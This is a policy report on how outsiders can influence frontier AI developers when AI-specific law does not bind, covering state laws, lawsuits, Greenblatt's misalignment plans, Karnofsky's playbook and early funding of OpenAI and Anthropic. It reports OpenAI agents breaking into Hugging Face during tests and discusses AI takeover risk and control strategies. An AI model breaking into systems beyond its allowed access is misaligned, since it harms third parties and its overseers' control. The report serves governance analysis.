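# Influencing how AGI is developed when laws and treaties are assumed not to constrain it

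## Who decides how AGI is built, and what it means for law not to bind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The companies best placed to build it are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and they compete with Meta, Elon Musk's AI business and several Chinese firms. Recent American state laws define a "large frontier developer" as a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model and earns more than $500 million a year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), probably only a handful of companies qualify today.

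Executives and researchers at these companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) sees this as the main barrier to governing AI from outside. States keep great power over markets and supplies such as chips, but private firms make many of the most important decisions.

Those firms still depend on others. Their computing power comes from specialised chips, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes, and the chips sit in data centres that need land, electricity and permits. Investors supply the capital. An estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) puts AI venture capital in California at $366 billion for 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies also need paying customers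 and skilled staff, who are scarce and can leave for a rival.

Public acceptance is harder to count as an input, but developers would notice its absence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an exit poll at the November midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. New York had already paused construction of large data centres for up to a year while it writes rules to protect the environment and its power grid, according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

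Leverage is the ability to change a frontier developer's decision by giving or withholding something it needs. It shrinks whenever the developer can get the same thing elsewhere. A company that cannot build in New York can build in another state, so the pause there will probably do little more than delay it and add some expense.

### What the assumption suspends

Most plans for making AGI go well rely on formal governance, meaning the AI-specific laws, regulations, licences and treaties that states make and enforce. Such a rule binds a frontier developer only if it changes what the developer does when it would rather do otherwise. Anthropic supported all three state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* recounts, and it now wants compulsory outside testing as well. A law that requires a company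 to do what it already does doesn't bind that company, though it may still be worth having because it also applies to less willing rivals.

This report assumes that formal governance does not bind developers while they build AGI. Even under that assumption, general law applies to them as it does to any other business, including contract, labour, company and competition law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has issued legal advisories to that effect, and his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies* repeats that companies must comply with existing law however fast the technology develops.

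Much private leverage depends on background law. An investor who provides money in return for a board seat relies on courts to enforce the agreement, as does a supplier who attaches conditions to a contract. Background law can also be an obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down together may face scrutiny from competition authorities.

### Three ways for law not to bind

Sometimes developers face no binding rule. Chesterman notes that when the member states of the United Nations adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to bringing their own digital legislation into line with international law but merely "called on" technology companies to respect it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* mentions a White House order of June 2026 that asked developers for early access to their models. The government checks that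 followed use classified benchmarks and are voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no law.

In other cases a rule exists but comes too late, or nobody enforces it. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Lateness is the more general worry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the political system to Treebeard, the slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In mid-2026 he thought that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years. Illinois will not require its first safety audits until January 2028. Amodei sells AI, which gives him reasons to think it will be powerful soon. But if his forecast is even roughly right, powerful AI will arrive at about the same time as the first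 required audits.

The remaining possibility is that a company complies only on paper. The state laws leave room for this by design. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), a large developer in Illinois must publish a safety framework, but it defines for itself the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the measures that follow. The auditor then checks whether the company kept to its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass. The law still forbids the company to lie about what it does, which is a real constraint but a much weaker one than a duty to be careful.

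Private actors can make up for some failures of law better than others. Where the legislature has written no rule, a large customer or an insurer can write one into a contract within weeks. They have no such advantage when a company complies only on paper, because they would have to see inside the company, which is about as hard for them as for a regulator.

### AI law in December 2026

Quite a lot of AI law now exists, though much of it has yet to take effect.

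| Law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; management of large-scale risks for the most advanced models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Rules for AI in sensitive uses and in regulated products | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
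| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Registration; published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Ownership disclosures and a ban on false statements, followed by a safety framework, annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 for the disclosures and the ban; 1 January 2028 for the rest |

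For a year, the European law applied to frontier models but nobody could enforce it. The European Commission has been able to investigate providers, order changes and impose fines only since August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Some asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had still not published a detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

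National authorities have been slower. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight EU member states had told the Commission of the contact point that each had to set up by August 2025. In the same article, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had in July 2026 broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

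In the United States, the states have moved to regulate AI ahead of the federal government. California's law has been in force for eleven months, going by the dates in a note from the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). New York's law closely follows it, with the same size thresholds but a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to a comparison in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois hold about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), and they hope for a de facto national standard.

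The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Even for a company just over the $500 million threshold, a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring the rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

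Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Eleven bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require plans for severe risks, incident reports and independent review. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that one of the bill's two original authors is now rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws.

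The harshest action against frontier developers so far rests on background law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under general doctrines such as negligence, according to PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026). By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states say its chatbot harms children and gives adults dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model.

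On 16 November California sued OpenAI too, over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance (an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community), according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the conduct. It also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter far more than the money. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

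The California case blurs the line between the two kinds of law. A judge who told OpenAI how to test its models would be doing a regulator's job under a doctrine far older than computers. The case still counts as background law because the doctrine applies to everyone, so this report's assumption does not exclude it.

### What has visibly changed

The AI-specific laws have mostly changed paperwork. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta did not. OpenAI also signed the separate European code on labelling AI-generated content and has extended its watermarks to audio, a real product change that has little to do with how anyone builds AGI. There is no publicly known case of a frontier developer delaying, withholding or retraining a model because one of these laws required it.

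Background law has a somewhat better record. OpenAI completed its conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure under a deal with California's attorney general. But a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups argues in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that the deal failed to protect the company's nonprofit mission, and wants the attorney general to reopen it.

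OpenAI also tightened its controls on AI agents after the July break-in and moved its tests into more isolated environments. It had announced stronger safeguards by October, before California sued, but Bonta's investigation was already open by then. Embarrassment, fear of liability and alarm at what the agents had done all gave the company reason to act, and nobody outside it can say how much each contributed. Statutes may also have effects that outsiders don't see, as when a company lawyer talks a product team out of something, and most of the legal duties are very new. Even so, as of December 2026, someone planning for AGI cannot point to a frontier model that AI-specific law has visibly made safer.

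### Fifteen levers and four questions

In a list posted to an online forum, one author gives fifteen ways to influence AI companies. Three are forms of direct work: taking a job at the company, building tools or datasets that it will use, and collaborating with it, for example as an outside tester. Three concern rules: regulating the company, suing it, and setting standards for it. Three influence how people think, through evidence and argument, ideas that spread, and what society admires or finds shameful. The other six are economic: investing in the company, selling to it, buying from it, competing with it, changing who is available for it to hire, and insuring it.

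The list identifies levers but does not assess how well any of them work. Its author gave it a day's thought and warned that the part on governance probably has gaps. The author also assumed that companies rather than governments will build AGI. If we assume that formal governance does not bind, regulation comes off the list, but lawsuits under general law remain.

Some of the levers depend on the company's goodwill. A researcher who gives a developer a better safety method may do a lot of good but, unlike a chip supplier, has no power over a developer that ignores it. The list includes rivals both as competitors and as partners in setting industry standards, though its author doubts that a body the companies finance and lead will change their behaviour much. A joint slowdown, such as the one company leaders called for in September 2026, would require much more of rivals than shared standards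 do.

To find out which methods of influence work, we have to look at cases where someone used them and ask the same four questions about each.

1. Who holds the leverage? The answer should name people who can act, since "the public" or "the market" cannot decide to withhold anything.
2. What can they withhold? Money, chips, labour and custom differ in how easily a developer can replace them.
3. What happened when they used it? A threat that nobody has carried out is weaker evidence than a decision that changed, and a decision that changed for a month is weaker than one that lasted.
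4. How far did the result depend on the state?

The last of these is the hardest to answer, because the state can be involved without passing any AI law. It may enforce a contract through its courts or be the largest customer. The threat of regulation can also lead companies to restrain themselves to avoid it, though that pressure would fade if they came to believe that no regulation was coming. The answer is easy for the New York pause on data centres. The state holds the leverage because it withholds permission to build, and there would be no pause without it.

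## The argument for planning as if law will not bind, and the objections

People can support AI law and still plan for the possibility that it fails. The argument for such planning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI advances faster than legislatures write and enforce laws, so binding rules may arrive after the decisions that matter most.
2. A few companies make those decisions.
3. People who want AGI to go well put most of their effort into policy.
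4. So some of that effort should go to measures that work even if law does not bind.

The first two premises are roughly right, but they support the conclusion less firmly than they seem to. The third is probably false as stated, and the argument needs a different one.

### Whether law is too slow

Amodei argued for the first premise at length in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He pointed out that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take four years to act on a single subject.

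Amodei also explains why Anthropic asked for so little law in 2023 and 2024. The company expected serious dangers but could not say what form they would take, and it feared that early rules would miss them. Anthropic had learned from its own safety policy that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Statutes are also much harder to rewrite than company policies, so Anthropic backed laws that mostly required disclosure.

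By mid-2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules, and proposed regulating AI much as aircraft are regulated. Outside testers would have to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. So Amodei accepts the first premise but concludes that governments should hurry. That inference is reasonable, because the slowness of law is as much a reason to start on it early as to look for other means of influence.

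Congress has so far been about as slow as Amodei feared. In June a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, put forward a draft bill (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and on 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. By September senators were negotiating their own text, which would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trahan released an outline of the rewritten House bill on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objects to a clause that would suspend state laws for three years, and told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on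 AI Regulation*).

States are quicker, having enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade association's count cited by Broadband Breakfast. But that count includes AI laws of every kind, and most of them probably don't affect the training of frontier models.

Even a law passed promptly can go out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months even if he had signed the bill. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

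There are two objections to the premise that law will not bind. First, a state can act without legislating, and the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in 2026 needed no new statute. Second, American politics has shifted towards regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and that members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers. The law firm still calls the scope and timing of any statute uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House.

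How far to accept the premise therefore depends on when one expects AGI to arrive. Someone who expects it in 2027 has good reason to doubt that a federal statute will be in force and enforced by then, while someone who expects it in 2037 has much less reason to doubt it.

### Who decides, and where the effort goes

The second premise needs less defence, since so few companies control the chips, capital and staff for frontier models. This concentration makes their decision-makers easier to influence, but it also makes the companies easier to regulate. For example, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers to report safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

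The evidence on the third premise is mostly opinion, and much of it counts against the premise. *Have we already lost?* (2026), written by one of the people who first proposed company safety policies, describes the strategy that many AI safety researchers followed in 2024. They hoped to gain time through companies' voluntary promises to pause if tests showed danger, and then to use moderately powerful AI to help with the remaining research. They thought it infeasible to halt AI development in the near term, so they were already planning for weak law. *Have we already lost?* also estimates that by 2026 Anthropic employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If that is even close to right, most of the field's effort has gone into a frontier developer.

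ControlAI, a campaign group that wants countries to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes a related complaint. The person who started its campaign argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that money and talent keep going to technical research, testing organisations and cautious think tanks rather than to telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction. ControlAI competes for that money, so it is not a neutral source. Still, neither account describes a field that has relied entirely on legislation.

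The argument survives if we replace the third premise with the one the conclusion needs, that some extra work on private measures would reduce risk at least as much as the same amount of extra work on policy. How much effort policy already receives matters only indirectly, because each additional person tends to achieve less in a crowded field. The new premise may be true even if policy is badly underfunded, but it may also be false. *Have we already lost?* reports that its author now thinks voluntary promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold, and cites Anthropic's decision to loosen its safety policy.

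### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by political will, meaning how much people in power are willing to do. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the worst outcome is that such systems take control from people. Each plan assumes a different lead time, the time available for safety work before competition forces developers to move ahead.

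| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, which cooperate closely and slow AI development | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures time for focused safety work | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little support and limited computing power | Almost none |

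Plan E is for a world in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, and its main task is to create more political will.

In Plan A, governments invest in safety for years while AI advances slowly. In Plan C, the leading company hurries to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the remaining safety research, and Greenblatt expects the result to be makeshift. In Plan D, a team with far fewer resources tries to get as much safety research as it can out of the company's models and to prepare for the same handover. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris describes such a team, with about 3% of a careless company's computing power.

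Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, though these are one researcher's judgements. Greenblatt also weighs how likely each situation is, and so recommends that most effort go to Plans C and D, where company leaders and staff matter most, rather than to Plan A.

Plans C, D and E roughly describe a world in which law does not bind, although a later version of Plan C, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, also covers a government that regulates as hard as it can without losing to China. That version assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and will slow down for several months if necessary. Even then, according to that version, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

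That concession should temper enthusiasm for working without law. Plans C and D may deserve the most attention because they are likely, but they would still be bad outcomes. Outsiders can also do a good deal under both plans. In Plan C, for example, a company has to be willing to give up months of its lead, and its investors, customers and staff can make that easier or harder.

### Karnofsky's playbook

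Greenblatt's scheme sets out what people should do once they know which situation they are in. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that they can do useful work without knowing. He contrasts a plan with a "playbook". Starting a company requires a plan, because doing nothing won't produce a company and several specific things have to go right. He thinks AI risk calls for a playbook instead, because humanity has some chance of avoiding catastrophe even if the people worried about it achieve little more, and a number of separate "plays" would each improve the odds.

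Karnofsky describes four kinds of work that could help. Researchers can work on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Companies and testers can agree on standards for dangerous capabilities and monitor whether developers keep to them. A careful AI company can succeed commercially, pay for safety research and set a good example for others. Security specialists can make it harder to steal a powerful model. Some success at any of these would help a little, and Karnofsky thinks great success at one of the first three could put the world in a very good position even if the others went badly.

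The strategy of setting standards shows how this could work without a statute. Several leading companies adopt a voluntary standard, perhaps one with many loopholes. Companies that refuse then look odd and have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Later, when a government decides to regulate, it hires the people who wrote the standard and copies their work.

Several unlikely plays can have a better chance than one plan that depends on many likely conditions, provided that one success is enough. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to work. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. If four independent plays each had just a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 59%.

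Both figures assume that the plays fail independently, which makes the playbook look better than it is. If company leaders stop caring about safety, alignment research goes unused, standards lapse and the careful company stops being careful, all at once. Karnofsky calls helping a careful company the trickiest play, because it may speed up the race and because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's leaders deserve their trust. He also has a personal stake in it. He disclosed at the time that his wife, Anthropic's president, owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

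The playbook does show that nobody has to choose permanently between law and private influence. But people still have to compare the two to decide what to do next year.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a small organisation can spend the next year on policy or on private measures. Policy work would raise the chance that law binds by 0.1 percentage points, and binding law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk from policy work is therefore 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 percentage points, or two in ten thousand.

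Private work would cut the risk by 0.03 points if law does not bind. If law does bind, private work adds only 0.01 points, because the law already makes developers do some of the same things. Write *p* for the chance that law binds. The expected gain from private work is

(1 − *p*) × 0.03 + *p* × 0.01 = 0.03 − 0.02*p*.

With a 30% chance that law binds, private work gains 0.024 points and comes out slightly ahead. The two are equal when *p* is 50%.

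The choice between policy work and private work depends on how much policy work raises the chance of binding law, as well as on how likely law is to bind. If policy work raised that chance by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, its gain would be 0.04 points, more than private work could achieve at any value of *p*. So someone who thinks law will probably fail should still work on it if a little effort would raise its chances a lot. If policy work raised the chance by only 0.05 points, private work would be at least as good however likely law was to bind.

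The effect of policy work probably also depends on *p*. Campaign money matters more in a close election than in a landslide, and lobbying may be similar. Suppose the effect is still 0.1 points when *p* is 30%, but is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so that it is largest when *p* is 50%. The table gives the expected cut in risk, in percentage points.

| Chance that law binds | Policy work, constant effect | Policy work, larger effect in a close contest | Private work |
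|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 30% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Assuming the larger effect in a close contest, policy work beats private work only when *p* is between about 38% and 83%. Outside that range, extra lobbying rarely changes the outcome, because the law will usually fail even with it or succeed without it. High confidence in law can therefore favour private work, as low confidence does.

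Nobody knows the real values, and the hardest to estimate is the effect of one more year of policy or private work. The example also leaves out any effect of private work on the law. At a 30% chance of binding law, private work leads by 0.004 points. That lead would disappear if private work lowered the chance that law binds by 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of what policy work adds, and would double if private work raised the chance by the same amount. Much of the dispute about planning without law is about whether private work helps or hinders legislation.

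### Four objections

**Private restraint may depend on the threat of regulation.** Political scientists call the pressure this threat puts on companies the shadow of the state. If it explains most private restraint, measures meant for a world without binding law would fail there.

The private schemes proposed for AI offer some support for this. Winter and Bullock discuss the two best-known designs, one by Dean Ball and one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which private bodies would do much of the regulating. Both designs rely on a competent government office to license or supervise those bodies. Karnofsky also lists the belief that regulation is inevitable among the reasons a company might adopt a voluntary standard.

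Recent events are harder to interpret. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. It mostly concerns measures such as internal and outside safety audits. Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, so the companies had little to fear from the White House. They may have signed because they were worried about the next Congress, or because a voluntary accord placed little burden on them. We can't tell which from the signatures. Older industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, provide more useful evidence because their self-regulation schemes ran for decades.

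The reply is that developers may behave better for years because they expect a law, even if it never passes or comes too late. Some leverage also doesn't depend on fear of regulation. A company that needs money will listen to investors who can provide it, whatever Congress is doing. The objection is therefore strong against relying on industry self-policing, but much weaker against relying on people who control something a developer needs.

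**Voluntary measures may delay law.** A legislator who sees companies hiring auditors and publishing safety policies may decide that the problem is being handled, and companies have an incentive to encourage that belief. Voluntary measures also give companies a say in what counts as adequate safety, which is a conflict of interest when they profit from faster deployment.

Winter and Bullock provide evidence for the opposite effect. The safety documents that California and New York require are much like those companies were already writing voluntarily. Karnofsky predicted that governments would do roughly this. Voluntary practice gave legislators something to copy and made it hard for companies to say the requirement was impossible to meet.

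But a law that copies voluntary practice tends to keep its weaknesses, including letting each company set its own thresholds. Voluntary measures may have made it easier to pass a law but harder to pass a demanding one. Two states are too few to show which effect is larger, and nobody can observe what laws legislators would have written without those measures. Supporters of private measures can reduce the danger by saying publicly that they also want legislation, and by pressing for commitments that a statute could later adopt.

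**Assuming failure may help to cause it.** If capable people decide that lawmakers won't listen, they stop talking to lawmakers, who then do nothing. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* says that this has already happened. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not tolerate talk of extinction or binding rules. The group went ahead anyway, and in little more than a year it briefed more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, 112 of whom backed its campaign. Most of the lawmakers it meets have not heard of AGI or the risk of extinction, so it regards ignorance as a bigger obstacle than disagreement. It also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

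A critic who replied to the essay counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats, among the 112 lawmakers. The rest were in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Another reader remarked that signing a statement is far easier than passing a law that stops companies from making money.

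The campaign refutes the claim that politicians will not discuss the subject, but it has yet to produce a law. Assuming that law will not bind does harm only if it leads people to abandon policy work. A government can stockpile vaccines and still try to prevent epidemics. The risk is greater in a small field, where the same few donors and experts would have to both pursue policy and plan for its failure. Some commenters on *What's the short timeline plan*, a post about what to do if AGI arrives soon, complained that a plan without governments leaves out an important means of influence. Amodei thinks that public alarm has made policymakers unusually open to action. If he is right, late 2026 would be a bad time to stop asking them to act.

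**Private leverage lacks democratic legitimacy.** Nobody elected the investors, engineers or foundation staff who would use it. ControlAI makes this objection in *Designing the DIP*, which sets out its plan for a legal ban. It criticises Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy by name for trying to place trusted people in AI companies and governments. In its view, this approach concentrates power in a small group that decides for itself who is trustworthy, and gives citizens no say. It adds that influential positions are few, so organisations with the same goals end up competing for them in secret.

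This charge is serious, and pointing to the high stakes does not answer it, since most people who seize power believe the stakes are high. A better reply is that if law does not bind, the executives of a few companies will otherwise decide how to build AGI, and nobody elected them either. Someone without a mandate who makes those executives explain themselves or accept an outside check may still leave the public with more influence than before.

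Whether that happens depends on the kind of leverage. Public demands from thousands of employees are easier to defend than a board seat that a donor obtains privately. Similarly, a customer's insistence on an outside audit is easier to defend than a demand for a private veto over the model. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI, and that AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in which checks people find sufficient, but the principle is sound. Pressure from private actors is easiest to justify when they apply it openly and a later government could overrule it.

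### If governments take control, or prepare to

Some people reject the second premise because they expect governments to take control of AGI before it is finished. They argue that states guard military power closely and that AGI would be a major source of it. Export and national security laws are already broad enough for governments to threaten a company that refuses to cooperate. Control could begin informally, with a few officials asking each developer to keep them up to date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, offers the most dramatic version of this prediction. According to Winter and Bullock, he expects the US government to stop private work on the most powerful AI and start its own project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, perhaps in 2027 or 2028.

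Even people who expect government control disagree about whether to welcome it. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances for a careless or malicious developer to cause a disaster. But a government project could intensify a race with China, and it would put enormous power in the hands of whoever ran the government.

If the government took control of AGI development, most private leverage over companies would lose its value. An investor's board seat gives little influence once officials make the decisions. Safety methods that any engineer can adopt would remain useful, and staff might keep their influence because the government would need the same scarce specialists. Anyone who thinks a takeover likely should therefore prefer private work that would still be useful afterward.

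Winter and Bullock propose a different response to slow law, under the name radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up their ability to regulate well later. They would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for independent testing and hire far more technical experts. They would let agencies update definitions, so that a threshold like the one in SB 1047 does not become outdated. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on this, because the stakes are so high that even a policy with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth its cost.

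In terms of the worked example, state capacity makes each later push for binding law more effective. It also partly answers the worry about haste, since a government that understands the technology is less likely to panic. But Winter and Bullock say that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and they assume transformative AI may arrive at any time in the next ten. If it comes within one or two, as Amodei says it could, much of the new capacity will not be ready.

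Some of it would help anyway. Independent testers can work for a customer or an insurer as well as for a regulator, and legal protection for whistleblowers makes it safer for employees to tell outsiders what a company is doing. Current protection is patchy. California's frontier AI law, for example, protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks.

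## Early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Donors can influence a developer by funding it while it is still small. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky then ran, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

### A board seat for $30 million

OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

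Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to whichever companies would build transformative AI. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified, with a start-up called Vicarious as a possible third. Open Philanthropy expected that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would influence the outcome far more than groups that only studied the risks. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI.

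After Elon Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed four directors, so Karnofsky had one vote in four. He gave up his board seat in 2021 because his wife was helping to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year and in November 2023 voted with the majority that briefly removed Sam Altman. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy had any right to choose Karnofsky's successor.

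Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership led OpenAI to do anything differently. The forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* gives a partial answer. A commenter who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter adds that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and names no decision that would have gone differently without him, so the evidence that his roughly four years on the board made a difference is thin.

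The same commenter doubts that OpenAI sold the seat, because start-ups often give seats to large early backers and Altman's attitude was that OpenAI would welcome Open Philanthropy but could manage without it. If the commenter is right, Karnofsky could vote and be heard on the board, but Open Philanthropy could not have got much by threatening to withhold the money.

### Anthropic's first investors

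The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round of $124 million. Anthropic also named as investors James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. Singh writes in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that individuals dominated the early rounds, and that some of these investors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

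Singh puts Anthropic's valuation in that round at $461 million, so the investors bought either 21% or 27% of the company, depending on whether the valuation includes their investment.

Much less is public about what they could vote on. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, though it isn't clear that any investor's terms gave him the seat. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* attributed his 2024 departure to his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser said the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. One critic found this odd, since a company that wants regulation should have no trouble with a director whose employer campaigns for it. The funder had wanted both a voice on the board and freedom in its policy work, and it gave up the board seat.

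The largest early stake belonged to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in its second round. According to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, this bought 13.5% of the company. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights.

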